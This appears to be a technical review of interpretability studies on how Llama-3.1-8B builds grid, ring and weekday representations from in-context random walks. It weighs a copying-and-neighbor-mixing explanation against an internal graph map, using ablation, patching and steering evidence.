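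Neighbor mixing may also explain why the plane of the first two components changed so much when Ransome gave the same words new places on the grid. In the mixing model, each axis of the plot is a weighted sum of the words' starting vectors. The weights depend on the words' places, so moving the words changes the plane. The planes should still overlap slightly because the sixteen words are the same. The model predicts a distance of about 1.32 between them on the scale Ransome used, where unrelated planes are about 1.41 apart. Ransome described the planes as barely aligned and gave the same explanation qualitatively.

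### What changes when the ring is shown as pairs

In a series of random pairs, only the second word of each pair is sure to follow one of its neighbors in the graph. If both orders within a pair are equally likely, a word is mixed with a neighbor in half of its occurrences and with a word drawn evenly from all ten in the other half.

Over many pairs, the random half of the predecessors adds the same average vector to every word, and principal component analysis subtracts it. Only the half that are neighbors change the arrangement. Their effect is half as strong, so the factor for each pattern is $1+\mu/2$ instead of $1+\mu$. The circle still comes first, with 44% of the variance, but the other patterns are stronger than after a walk. In a short context, the random predecessors also add noise.

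Researchers could test this directly by averaging the representations of the pairs' first words separately from those of the second words. If one round of mixing produces the geometry, the averages for second words should form a ring and those for first words should not, because each first word follows a random word. If the model has changed how it represents *apple* in this context, the ring should appear in both sets of averages.

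Prediction is also harder for a copier on the ring, where only about 60% of the words that follow *apple* are its neighbors. A circuit that predicted earlier successors in proportion to their frequency would put only about 60% of its probability on neighbors, no matter how long the context. To do better, it would need to favor the most common successors or distinguish the first word of a pair from the second. Arditi's experiments cover only the walk on the 4 by 4 grid, so they don't show whether Llama does either.

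### Single activations

More direct evidence comes from Arditi's plot of individual vectors, with its clusters between the averages of the current and the preceding word. Vectors for *math* after *plane*, for example, tend to lie between *math* and *plane*, and those for *math* after *egg* between *math* and *egg*. (Neither word is next to *math* on Park and colleagues' printed grid, so the words must have had different places in this walk.)

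Neighbor mixing predicts this. In the simple model, the vector for *math* after *plane* is the sum of the two starting vectors, which falls near the midpoint between the two words' averages. If the preceding word had less weight, the vector would be closer to the average for *math*, so one could estimate the weight from the positions of the clusters. Comparing this vector with the one for *plane* after *math* would give another estimate, since the two would be identical at full weight.

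The plot is good evidence that information about the preceding word is still present at layer 26 and shifts the vector toward that word. The same word appears in several places depending on which word came before it, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that each word has moved to one fixed place on an internal map. But the plot shows the vectors in only two dimensions, chosen to display the grid. Other directions could also encode the current word's place in the graph, independently of the preceding word.

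### Real heads don't copy whole vectors

Arditi points out that the mixing formula simplifies what attention heads do. The formula adds the preceding word's whole vector, but a head first multiplies that vector by two learned matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, the product of these matrices has a rank of at most 128, so a single head can pass on at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, and it can rotate or stretch them.

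How much this matters depends on the direction of the copy. Let $b$ be the part of a word's copied vector that points along the original, and $c$ the squared length of the copy, both relative to an original of length 1. On the ring, the variance of each pattern is then multiplied on average by

$$1+2b\mu+c\mu^2$$

A perfect copy has $b=c=1$, which gives $(1+\mu)^2$ again. If the head turns every vector at right angles to all the originals, $b$ is zero and only $\mu^2$ remains, so the sign of the eigenvalue no longer matters. The checkerboard pattern, whose eigenvalue is −1, would then become the first principal component, and the one-wave and four-wave patterns would tie for second. The vectors would contain full information about each word's neighbors, but the usual plot wouldn't show a ring.

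So the geometry depends on heads that copy a word into roughly the directions it already occupies. A head that kept 128 dimensions and discarded the rest would do this only weakly. With random starting vectors, $b$ and $c$ would both be 1/32, and the circle's share of the variance would rise from 22% to about 24%. Llama has many heads and layers, and its heads may preserve the directions in which words differ most, so the real effect can be much larger. The clusters between the averages suggest that the copies keep some of their direction, at least in the plotted plane. Measuring $b$ and $c$ for the top previous-token heads on the sixteen words would show whether mixing is strong enough to explain the result.

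### Damage from the ablation itself

Setting a head's output to zero removes its average contribution to later layers as well as the information it carries about the walk, and those layers may work poorly without that average. Previous-token heads also have uses besides graph tracing, such as joining the fragments of a long word. If zeroing the top 32 previous-token heads impaired the model generally, the low accuracy and the missing grid would be weaker evidence about this circuit.

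Removing 32 random heads as a control lowers accuracy by only about five points, which rules out the simplest version of this concern. But a random head may contribute little to any task, while Arditi selected the other ablated heads for their strong attention patterns. Replacing each head's output with its average over other texts would disrupt the model less than setting it to zero, and measuring the ablated model's predictions on ordinary text would show how much general damage remains. Arditi also compares the grids by eye. A score such as the normalized energy could show whether removing induction heads weakens the grid or leaves it fully intact.

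*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on a harder task. It set the outputs of all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The two smaller models fell to chance, while removing equal numbers of other heads had little effect. The 3-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy but still beat chance. Llama-3.1-8B is larger and lost only its 32 highest-scoring induction heads, so the remaining 0.40 could come from weaker induction heads or a different mechanism.

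The conference abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* claims that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance, which is more than this evidence shows. The ablations show that the heads are necessary for most of the accuracy. To show that they are also sufficient, researchers would have to disable everything except the circuit and the parts it needs, and find that the model still reaches 0.90.

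### The grid appears too late

The biggest difficulty for neighbor mixing, as Arditi acknowledges, is that previous-token heads are active long before the grid is clear. A shortage of examples explains little of this delay. Park and colleagues use sixteen parallel walks, so each word occurs dozens of times by the time the 50-token window is full, and its neighbors appear before it about equally often. If the strength of mixing were constant, the grid should be nearly as clear after 50 tokens as it ever gets, because a longer context doesn't put more vectors into the window. Yet in the plots from Llama, the grid is still forming between 200 and 1,400 tokens.

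Something in the model must therefore change as it processes more context. One candidate is the repeated averaging in Yang and colleagues' theory. Another is induction heads, which also copy neighboring words into the current vector when they retrieve successors, and have more to copy as the context grows. The grid remains after the top 32 induction heads are removed, so they can't be its only source, but they could still strengthen it. A third possibility is that heads attending to earlier occurrences of the same word add traces of all the neighbors that preceded it, whereas a previous-token head provides only the latest one.

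Plots at several context lengths for each ablation would help distinguish these explanations. If induction heads cause the late improvement, the grid without them should look about the same at 200 tokens as at 1,400.

### Steps the model has never seen

Links that haven't yet appeared in the text provide the strongest test of the copying explanation. An induction circuit can't copy a step that the walk hasn't taken, but a model with an internal map of the graph could infer some of these links.

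*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) comes close to testing whether copying explains the result. A model reads random walks on a 6 by 6 lattice, then a five-token test walk that it has not seen before. The model learns the structure with longer contexts, and the paper concludes that it isn't relying solely on copying. But a new walk can consist entirely of familiar steps. The lattice has 120 possible steps, and an induction circuit can reproduce any that have already appeared in the context. The result is evidence against copying only to the extent that the model predicts steps that were missing from its context.

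Arditi limits the claim to a task where recalling word pairs is enough, and mentions other settings where changes in the representations may matter more. One is a setting studied by Yona and colleagues, where examples in the context override a word's usual meaning and affect what the model does. Another is hierarchical tasks, where the correct next word can depend on more than the current one. The grid is unusually well suited to copying because the current word determines all the valid next words.

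## Does the model use the geometry, and does it track the whole graph?

Copying word pairs can account for most of the model's accuracy, but the model might also use the geometry of its word representations. One way to test this is to change the geometry directly and see whether the predictions change.

Whether the model uses the geometry is a separate question from whether it represents anything about the graph beyond the steps it has read. A model could use a word's position in the plot to retrieve the words it has seen follow that word, and still be unable to infer a link it hasn't seen. It could also infer unseen links by some means that doesn't show up in the plot.

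### Moving a word to another place in the plot

Park and colleagues ran a causal test that they describe as a proof of concept. They took the vector $h_i$ at the last position of the text, where the word is $i$, and changed its leading principal components to match those of another word $j$:

$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_{k=1}^{m}\langle \bar h_j-h_i,\,u_k\rangle\,u_k$$

Here $u_k$ is a unit vector along the $k$-th component, $\bar h_j$ is the average of $j$'s vectors over the last 200 tokens, and $m$ is 2 or 3. The edit leaves the vector unchanged in all other directions. If a walk on the grid ends at *apple* and the target is *phone*, the edited vector has *phone*'s position in the plot but is otherwise still *apple*'s vector. The test is whether the model now predicts *mango* or *code*, the neighbors of *phone*.

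They generated 1,000 random contexts and moved the last word of each to every other place in the graph. The table shows how often the top prediction was a neighbor of the target, how often at least one of the top three was, and how much probability the target's neighbors received in total:

| Graph | Edit | Top prediction | Top three | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | None | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
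| Grid | Random vector | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Grid | Two components | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Grid | Three components | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Ring | None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ring | Random vector | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Ring | Two components | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Ring | Three components | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Honeycomb | None | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Honeycomb | Random vector | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
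| Honeycomb | Two components | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Honeycomb | Three components | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

The last two rows correct an apparent error in the paper, which prints 0.32 and 0.46 as the top-three rates and 0.69 and 0.82 as the probabilities. Those values are impossible. A word on the honeycomb has at most three neighbors. If none of the target's neighbors is among the top three words, each of those three words has at least as much probability as any neighbor, so the neighbors together have at most half of the probability. A top-three rate of 0.32 would therefore limit the average probability to 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.66, below the printed 0.69. Swapping the two values in each row removes the contradiction. The other honeycomb rows are already in the right order.

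On the grid, changing two of 4,096 dimensions raises the success rate from 17% to 57%, a large effect for such a small edit. Changing a third dimension as well raises it to 68%. After a long walk, the unedited model gives about 90% of its probability to the actual word's neighbors, so the edits move the predictions roughly half to two thirds of the way to the new place. Park and colleagues conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

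The ring's baseline of 0.20 is odd because it matches random guessing among the ten words. A model that always predicted a neighbor of the actual word would predict a neighbor of the target only one time in nine, or about 0.11. Perhaps the contexts consisted of complete pairs, which would make the next word unpredictable. If so, the edit gave the model a preference for certain words instead of redirecting an existing one.

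### A new position or a new word?

Later layers might treat the edited coordinates as a place on a map and find the words around it. But the edit might also make the vector resemble that of the target word, *phone*, so that induction heads retrieve the words that followed *phone* earlier in the text, as if the text had ended with *phone*. In that case, the geometry would matter only because it helps identify the word.

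Neighbor mixing shows how two coordinates could change a word's identity. Take the ring of ten fruits and vegetables, shown as a walk, and suppose that the starting vectors are at right angles and have length 1. The walk ends with *banana apple*, so the last vector is the sum of the starting vectors for those two words. Now move it to the place of *pear*, on the opposite side of the ring. The plane of the circle is itself made of the words' starting vectors, so the edit changes how much of each word the vector contains:

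| Word | Amount before the edit | Amount after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| *apple* (actual word) | 1 | 0.28 |
| *banana* (preceding word) | 1 | 0.35 |
| *pear* (target) | 0 | 0.72 |
| *carrot* (neighbor of *pear*) | 0 | 0.65 |
| *orange* (neighbor of *pear*) | 0 | 0.52 |

The vector now contains more of *pear* than of any other word. An induction head that matched words by these amounts would mostly attend to what had followed *pear*. If the model's output depended directly on the amounts, *carrot* and *orange* would also become more likely. Neither process requires a map. Llama's vectors are more complicated than this, but the calculation shows that if the words' own vectors define the axes, changing a position can't be separated from changing a word.

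The effect of the third component supports the same conclusion. Two coordinates are enough to specify a position on a ring, but adding a third raised the success rate from 61% to 77%, perhaps because it helped identify the target word. One of the first two components may also have reflected something other than the ring, as in Llama-3.2-1B. The appendix doesn't specify which layer Park and colleagues edited.

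The grid survives when the top induction heads are switched off, so repeating the edit with those heads off would help. If the predictions still moved to the target's neighbors, that would be evidence that some other part of the model uses the position.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests finer movements in Llama-3.1-8B. It fits a curved surface to the activations for a 5 by 5 grid and moves a vector along that surface, which can shift the predictions along one dimension of the graph without changing them along the other. Moving the vector in a straight line instead makes the predictions jump, which the paper calls "teleportation". The same holds on a 9 by 9 cylinder, where the model gives more than 80% of its probability to valid neighbors after 2,048 tokens. The arrangement of the activations corresponds closely to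 the arrangement of the predictions. But because the surface is fitted to the words' vectors, it passes near the vector of each word along the way, so moving along it could simply replace one word with the next.

### Removing the plotted directions

Ransome removed the geometry instead of editing it. The plotted plane varies slightly between walks, even when the words keep their places, so Ransome took the first two components from each of ten runs and looked for directions that all ten shared. Three directions captured 93.3% of the variation. Removing them lowered the probability the model assigned to valid neighbors from 89.4% to 69.5%, averaged over ten prompts of 1,500 tokens. Removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

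Ransome then removed the three directions while also ablating attention heads. With the top 32 copy heads switched off, removing the directions lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, barely above the 18.8% that Ransome gives for guessing. With only the top two heads off, the combined interventions also lowered accuracy more than either did alone. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads contribute to accuracy, and that something besides the top two heads helps to build the geometry.

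The experiment is evidence against the strongest version of Arditi's byproduct claim, that removing these directions would not affect the model's predictions. It is weaker evidence that the grid-like arrangement itself matters, because the random control is too easy to pass. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 0.1% of a typical vector's squared length, so removing them does almost nothing. Ransome instead removed some of the most important of the only 15 dimensions in which the averages of sixteen words differ.

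Three random directions from within those 15 dimensions would be a fairer control. If removing them lowered accuracy just as much, accuracy would depend on the model telling the words apart, not specifically on the grid. Matsutani and colleagues, who erase graph directions on another task, acknowledge that random subspaces don't control for the loss of other task-relevant information.

A model can have the geometry and still predict poorly. Lepori and colleagues found that the geometry forms about equally well when the walk is in the user's message, but that models then struggle to name a valid next word.

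### A grid and a ring over the same words

To test whether the model infers a whole graph, Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed two graphs in one context, the 4 by 4 grid and a ring of 16 words. Each 100-token segment of the text comes from a walk on the ring with probability $\rho$ and otherwise from a walk on the grid. In one version, the graphs use different words. In another, they share the same 16, so *apple* has one set of neighbors in the grid segments and another in the ring segments. At $\rho=0.5$, a context of 1,400 tokens contains about seven segments from each graph.

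They report that Llama-3.1-8B then represents both graphs at once in orthogonal subspaces. In their view, a circuit that copied local transitions would instead blend the two graphs together.

Neighbor mixing, however, predicts that both graphs can be recovered from such a blend. Suppose half of the words before *apple* are its grid neighbors and half are its ring neighbors. A pattern that changes smoothly across the grid looks almost random on the ring, because the same words have unrelated places there. Averaging over grid neighbors therefore preserves the pattern, while averaging over ring neighbors nearly cancels it. Averaged over random placements, one round of mixing multiplies the ring's one-wave patterns by about 1.43, the grid's smoothest patterns by about 1.36, and a pattern unrelated to either graph by 0.93. The smooth patterns of both graphs therefore stand out in the same set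 of averages, although individual principal components may combine them.

The subspaces' orthogonality adds little, because principal components are orthogonal by construction and two unrelated planes in 15 dimensions are usually close to orthogonal. Kowalyshyn and colleagues did not measure the angles between the subspaces, and they leave the comparison with the graphs' eigenvectors to future work. According to its caption, their main figure has both sets of links drawn over the same plots, so it shows the two graphs in one plane rather than in two separate ones.

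### A penalty for complicated graphs

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also fit a model of belief to the accuracy curves, adapting earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues. The idea is that the language model starts out skeptical of each graph and becomes convinced as evidence accumulates. The predicted accuracy on graph $k$ is

$$\hat p_k=p_{0,k}+(q_k-p_{0,k})\,\sigma\!\left(b_k+\gamma_k(\rho_kN)^{1-\alpha_k}\right)$$

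where $N$ is the context length and $\rho_k$ is the share of the text that comes from graph $k$. Accuracy rises from $p_{0,k}$ to $q_k$, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that the probe also used. The evidence has strength $\gamma_k$ and diminishing returns set by $\alpha_k$. The starting bias $b_k$ is lower for a more complicated graph:

$$b_k=b_0-\lambda\,C_k$$

The complexity $C_k$ is four bits per link, or 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive $\lambda$ would mean the language model needs more evidence to accept a more complex graph. Kowalyshyn and colleagues expect pure copying to give a $\lambda$ of about zero, because induction heads record transitions the same way for any graph.

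The fitted $\lambda$ was positive with shared words and with separate words, though the paper doesn't report its value. A version with separate curves for the two graphs also scored better than one with a single curve, even after a penalty for its three extra parameters. With shared words, the fitted $b_0$ was −15, the lowest value allowed, which the paper says may have biased $\lambda$ toward zero.

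The penalty is hard to interpret because there are only two graphs. Two starting biases always determine $\lambda$ exactly:

$$\lambda=\frac{b_{\text{ring}}-b_{\text{grid}}}{32}$$

Anything that makes accuracy rise earlier on the ring can therefore look like a preference for simplicity. Copying could have this effect. A walk returns to the same word after two steps half of the time on the ring and a third of the time on the grid, so a model that copies would have something to copy sooner on the ring. Testing the penalty would require many graphs in which the number of links and the rate of return vary separately.

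Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that accuracy on the grid starts to rise sharply later as the ring's share of the text grows. They attribute this delay to competition between the graphs, and they think copying can't explain it. But when more of the text comes from the ring, there are fewer grid steps to copy. A copier that needed 200 tokens of grid walk would need 400 tokens of text if half came from the ring. The fitted formula already includes this effect, because it counts only each graph's share of the context.

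Predictions just after a change of segment would reveal more. For a word that hasn't yet appeared in the new segment, a model that only copies can draw only on the word's successors in earlier segments, which come from both graphs. A model that had detected the ring's return could favor the ring's successors right away.

### Transferring and steering activations

For their causal tests, Kowalyshyn and colleagues paired 200 grid contexts with 200 ring contexts of 1,400 tokens, each pair ending in the same word. They used activation patching: they ran the model on the ring context but replaced the vector at the last position, after a chosen layer, with the one from the grid context. The score compares the average logit (the raw value that the model converts into a probability) of the word's grid neighbors with that of its ring neighbors. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1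 means it fully restored the grid context's preference.

The effect was 0.598 after layer 16, 0.860 after layer 26 and 0.987 after layer 30. Any mechanism would produce high values in late layers, because by layer 30 of 32 the vector at the last position nearly determines the prediction, so the patch mostly transfers a finished answer. The patch would work just as well if induction heads had produced that answer by copying from the grid walk. The layer 16 value is more informative because it shows that much of the relevant information is already at the last position halfway through the model.

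*Context Is King* (2026) states a similar limit of its patching experiments. The experiments locate the layers where a rule from the context takes effect, but don't show that the geometric axis carries that rule.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by separately scoring the grid neighbors whose links to the last word never appeared in the ring context. For these held-out links, the contrast in logits was −2.8 after layer 16, 0.49 after layer 26 and 2.0 after layer 30. But the patch came from a run on 1,400 tokens of grid walk, where each step occurs about 29 times, so the model had already read these links in that run. The result shows that the patch carries information missing from the ring context, but it is not evidence that the model inferred an unseen link.

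They also tested steering by computing the average difference between the last vectors of grid and ring contexts, using 1,000 contexts per graph. They then added multiples of this difference to the last vector in new ring contexts. Adding the unscaled difference closed 9% of the gap between the two preferences, and adding five times the difference closed 45%. A random vector of the same length closed 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had practically no effect. Subtracting the real difference moved the preference the other way.

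One direction favors the grid over the ring, but this may have a simple explanation if the words keep their places across contexts. Words inside the grid are more common in grid walks, and a word's grid neighbors are more likely than its ring neighbors to be these inner words. A general preference for inner words would therefore raise the grid's score whatever the current word is. If the words were placed differently in every context, one fixed vector couldn't produce this preference, and the result would be better evidence of an abstract signal for the type of graph. The paper doesn't specify whether the placement changed. The vector had much less effect on the held-out links, as one would expect from a general preference.

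Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph work in parallel, and that neither is sufficient alone. Arditi's head ablations support the claim that inference alone is insufficient, since accuracy falls sharply without the copying heads. The evidence that copying alone is insufficient is much weaker. An induction circuit with neighbor mixing is compatible with the two visible graphs, the positive penalty and the patching results, and perhaps with the steering results too. A second mechanism is possible but not needed to explain these experiments.

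### Links between groups of words

A convincing test would have to remove a link from the only context the model reads, but on the ordinary grid the result would be hard to interpret. If the walk never stepped between *milk* and *sand*, the model would read *milk* more than a hundred times without once seeing *sand* follow it. That would be good evidence that the two aren't linked, so a failure to predict *sand* would be little help in deciding whether the model had a map.

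*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* contains an experiment that largely avoids this problem. The study also uses a 6 by 6 lattice with one word per node, but in this experiment the walk takes place on a hidden 4 by 4 lattice, and each of the 16 nodes has four words with similar meanings, such as animals or foods. At every step, the program writes one of the current node's four words at random. Two linked nodes can therefore appear as 16 different word pairs in each direction, or 768 pairs over the whole lattice. In 2,048 tokens, each pair occurs only about 2.7 times on average, and about 7% of the pairs would be missing by chance, so the absence of a particular pair is only weak evidence that the walk cannot produce it.

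The model is Gemma 2 27B, without instruction tuning. After the long context, it gave higher logits to words from neighboring nodes than to words from other nodes. The researchers also removed certain word pairs from the long context, then used those pairs in a short test walk. The logit gap between neighbors and non-neighbors was still 2.2 standard deviations larger than after a short context. It differed from the gap after the complete long context by 0.78 standard deviations.

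However, the score doesn't require the model to predict the missing word, because it combines the logits of all words from the neighboring nodes. Suppose *rain* and *snow* belong to one node, *dog* and *cat* belong to a neighboring one, and the missing pair is *rain dog*. The model may have read *rain cat*, along with many pairs linking *rain* to its other neighboring nodes. A model that only copies words it has seen paired with *rain* would give those words high logits and could score well without predicting *dog*. A stricter measure would compare the missing word's logit with that of an equally common word from a non-neighboring node.

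Even a correct prediction of *dog* might need only a looser kind of copying. *Rain* and *snow* have similar vectors from training, so an induction head that attends to what followed earlier cases of *rain* could also attend to what followed *snow*. If *snow dog* had appeared, the head would retrieve *dog*. This requires generalizing from one word to a similar one, which is more than recalling pairs, but it doesn't require a representation of the whole lattice. Giving each node four unrelated words would remove this shortcut, because the model would then have to learn from the walk which words belong together.

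The study's repeat control for the 6 by 6 lattice is also too weak to rule out copying. In some contexts, the researchers inserted the five-word test walk once near the beginning, to see whether the model benefited from having read it before. This changed the neighbors' logits by only a tenth of a standard deviation. But a context of 1,024 tokens already contains each of the 120 possible steps eight or nine times, so one more example should hardly matter to a circuit that copies word pairs. The control only shows that the model doesn't depend on having read the whole test sequence.

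### Straighter paths through activation space

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* also examines the path that the residual stream takes from one token to the next. If $x_k$ is the vector at position $k$ and $v_k=x_{k+1}-x_k$ is the step to the next position, the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

$$c_k=\arccos\frac{v_k\cdot v_{k+1}}{\lVert v_k\rVert\,\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert}$$

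An angle of zero means the path continues in a straight line, so a model could predict the next vector by extending the last step. The study defines straightening as the decrease in a sequence's average angle between the first layer and a later one. On ordinary text, straightening is greatest in the middle layers, and shuffling the words reduces it.

On the 6 by 6 lattice, the test walks were straighter after a long context than after a short one, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference was 1.16 on the hidden lattice and 0.6 for the withheld word pairs. Straightening correlated at 0.99 with the logits of valid neighbors across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. But that is only five points, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context will correlate strongly. The study included no causal interventions, so it doesn't show that straighter paths improve the predictions.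 It also found no consistent straightening of the answers in few-shot tasks, where the model answers questions after reading examples.

Straightening can't distinguish a map from neighbor mixing either. If every word has an independent vector of the same length, the angle between successive steps is about 120 degrees. On a perfect map of a large square grid, the walk continues straight a quarter of the time, turns left or right half of the time, and turns back a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 90 degrees. Now suppose that there is no map, and a head simply adds a fraction $a$ of the preceding word's vector to each word's own. As long as no word repeats, the angle satisfies

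$$\cos c=-\frac{(1-a)^2}{1+a^2+(1-a)^2}$$

This gives 120 degrees with $a=0$, about 100 with $a=0.5$, and exactly 90 with $a=1$. A previous-token head can therefore straighten the path as much as a perfect map would. The increase with context length still needs an explanation, as does the late appearance of the grid.

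## When do the words' usual meanings persist?

The sixteen words on the grid have no obvious relation to one another, so a walk over them contradicts little of what the model learned in training. But the days of the week already have an order. If a text keeps putting Monday next to Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the model has evidence for two incompatible arrangements of the same words. Park and colleagues found both arrangements in Llama-3.1-8B. The calendar order remained more prominent in the activations, although the predictions came to follow the new order.

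### The circle of weekdays

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for structures that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then grouped similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group accounts for. In both models, one group's plot showed the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and another's showed the months. The circle was usually in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active.

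A model can form such a circle without doing any calendar arithmetic. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) trained a small transformer on the WikiText-103 text collection to list the words that had already appeared in a passage. That task doesn't require knowing the order of the months, but the model's representations of them still formed an ordered circle. The paper calls these structures a byproduct of compressing the data. If months that are close in the year tend to occur in the same passages, their co-occurrence provides the same kind of evidence about their order that a random walk provides about its graph.

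Larger models do use the circle for arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as *Two days from Monday is*. Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. To test the circle's role, they fitted a projection that places day number $\alpha$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Researchers moved the vector for the day in the prompt to another day's position on the circle of weekdays and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the other day's. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about the 7 expected from random guessing.

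Ordinary text changes the weekdays' vectors without changing the days' order. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) collected 16-token web excerpts ending in a weekday and made seven versions of each, one for each day. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for a given day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the radius of the weekday circle. Subtracting the average of each excerpt's seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clusters in calendar order. Most of the scatter therefore came from the preceding text shifting all seven days together. Principal component analysis removes such a shared shift, so a context can reorder the days in a plot only if it affects them differently.

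### Seven days on a shuffled ring

Park and colleagues created such a context by shuffling the seven days of the week around a ring and giving the model random pairs of neighbors, as they had with the ten fruits and vegetables. In the ring they show, no two neighbors are consecutive days of the week, so every link conflicts with the usual order. Only 23 of the 360 possible rings have this property.

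At layer 21, the first two principal components of the days' average vectors still show the calendar circle, and the links of the new ring cross it to form a star. In the third and fourth components, the same links form a ring. Seven points can span up to six dimensions once their average is subtracted, and the two circles use only four.

The predictions change differently. At first, the model tends to predict days in calendar order. This tendency weakens very quickly as the model reads pairs that violate the calendar, then declines slowly while predictions that follow the new ring become more common.

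Even a model that ignored the calendar should put some probability on calendar neighbors. The first word of each pair is random, so a model that predicted each next word in proportion to how often it had followed the current word in the context would put about 64% of its probability on the new neighbors and 14% on the two calendar neighbors. If the accuracy curves include both words of each pair, a calendar score near 0.14 is therefore not evidence that the old meaning persists. Scoring only the second word of each pair would remove this ambiguity.

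Park and colleagues also computed the Dirichlet energy on the new ring separately for each pair of components. The energy falls in the third and fourth components, where the new ring appears, and they conclude that the energy minimization takes place in those components. This result partly repeats what the plots already show. If the new ring links days two apart, for example, a perfect circle of days in calendar order has a normalized energy of 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.33 of a random arrangement. As long as the first two components show the calendar circle, the energy in them can fall substantially only if the circle shrinks.

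The plot of the third and fourth components also needs a control, because training could leave more than one circular pattern among the days. For instance, a pattern that completes two cycles per week places days three apart next to each other, and one that completes three cycles does the same for days two apart. If the shuffled ring happened to link only days two apart or only days three apart, it could appear in the lower components before the model had read any pairs. This explanation is unlikely, since only two of the 23 rings are like this, but plots for several shuffles, or for the beginning of the context, would rule it out.

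### Outweighed or erased

In the weekday experiment, unlike on the grid, the structure that accounts for most of the variance among the words is not the one that governs the model's predictions. Principal component analysis measures only how much variance a structure accounts for. The predictions depend on which directions the later layers respond to, and the words may differ relatively little in those directions.

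An experiment by Gupta and colleagues illustrates the difference. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form *It was {time} on {day}*, with 22 clock times and seven days. The weekday circle was still there, but it moved to the second and third principal components. The first mostly reflected the time, which was a larger source of variation. In prompts such as *The train leaves on Wednesday at around*, they then moved the day's vector up to halfway toward the next or previous day on the circle, which changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large steps in a direction outside the circle's plane made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

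When the grid fills the first two components in a plot of unrelated words, the words' usual meanings may still be present but weaker than the grid. Even in the simple neighbor-mixing model, the two plotted components contain only about 37% of the variance on the 4 by 4 grid, and the other 63% could include a great deal of the words' usual meanings.

To tell these apart, one could train a probe on ordinary text to separate foods from other words, then apply it to *apple*, *egg*, *rock* and the rest after 1,400 tokens of the walk. If the probe still worked, the food meaning would have survived. If it failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the walk might have shifted the vectors outside the range the probe was trained on.

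Park and colleagues have described the weekday result in two ways. In the abstract of their workshop paper, they write that examples in the context can "override semantic priors" by building a representation in dimensions the prior doesn't use. In the abstract of their later paper, they write that the new structure "is unable to dominate the pretrained structure". The statements are compatible if the first is about the predictions and the second is about the variance. But "override" is a misleading description of the activations, because the new ring appears alongside the calendar circle without replacing it.

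### An illustration with two rings

Neighbor mixing can produce this combination. Suppose the new ring links each day to the day two later, in the order Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. If a previous-token head adds the preceding day's whole vector during a walk, the average vector for Monday gains half of Wednesday's vector and half of Saturday's.

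Mixing multiplies each circular pattern by $1+\mu$, where $\mu$ is the factor for averaging over neighbors. For the calendar circle and the new ring, this gives

$$1+\cos\frac{4\pi}{7}\approx 0.78,\qquad 1+\cos\frac{2\pi}{7}\approx 1.62$$

The calendar circle shrinks to 0.78 times its starting size and the new ring grows to 1.62 times its own. The calendar circle still lies in the first two principal components if it starts more than 1.62/0.78, or about 2.1, times as large as the ring, which means its variance must start about 4.4 times as large.

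Park and colleagues showed the model random pairs, which halve the effect of mixing. The effect also depends on which days the ring links:

| New ring links days | Text | Calendar circle | New ring | Head start the calendar needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two apart | Walk | 0.78 | 1.62 | 2.1 times |
| Two apart | Random pairs | 0.89 | 1.31 | 1.5 times |
| Three apart | Walk | 0.10 | 1.62 | 16 times |
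| Three apart | Random pairs | 0.55 | 1.31 | 2.4 times |

Suppose the calendar circle starts three times as large as each of the other two circular patterns, and so has 82% of the variance. After one round of mixing with random pairs of days two apart, it has 78%, the new ring has 19% and the third pattern has 3%. The calendar circle would then fill the first two components and the new ring the next two, as in Llama, even without competition between two maps.

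The table also suggests an experiment with Llama. A walk that links days three apart should almost remove the calendar circle, while a walk that links days two apart should leave most of it. If Llama kept the circle equally well in both cases, something other than one round of mixing would have to be maintaining it.

Individual vectors would provide another test of mixing. In the plane of the calendar circle, the sum of Monday's and Wednesday's positions points toward Tuesday. If mixing occurs, a Monday that follows a Wednesday should therefore shift toward Tuesday, and a Monday that follows a Saturday should shift toward Sunday. These shifts cancel in the average. Gupta and colleagues found little sign that days in ordinary text fall in the gaps between neighboring days on the circle, so a clear shift in the shuffled text would be good evidence of mixing.

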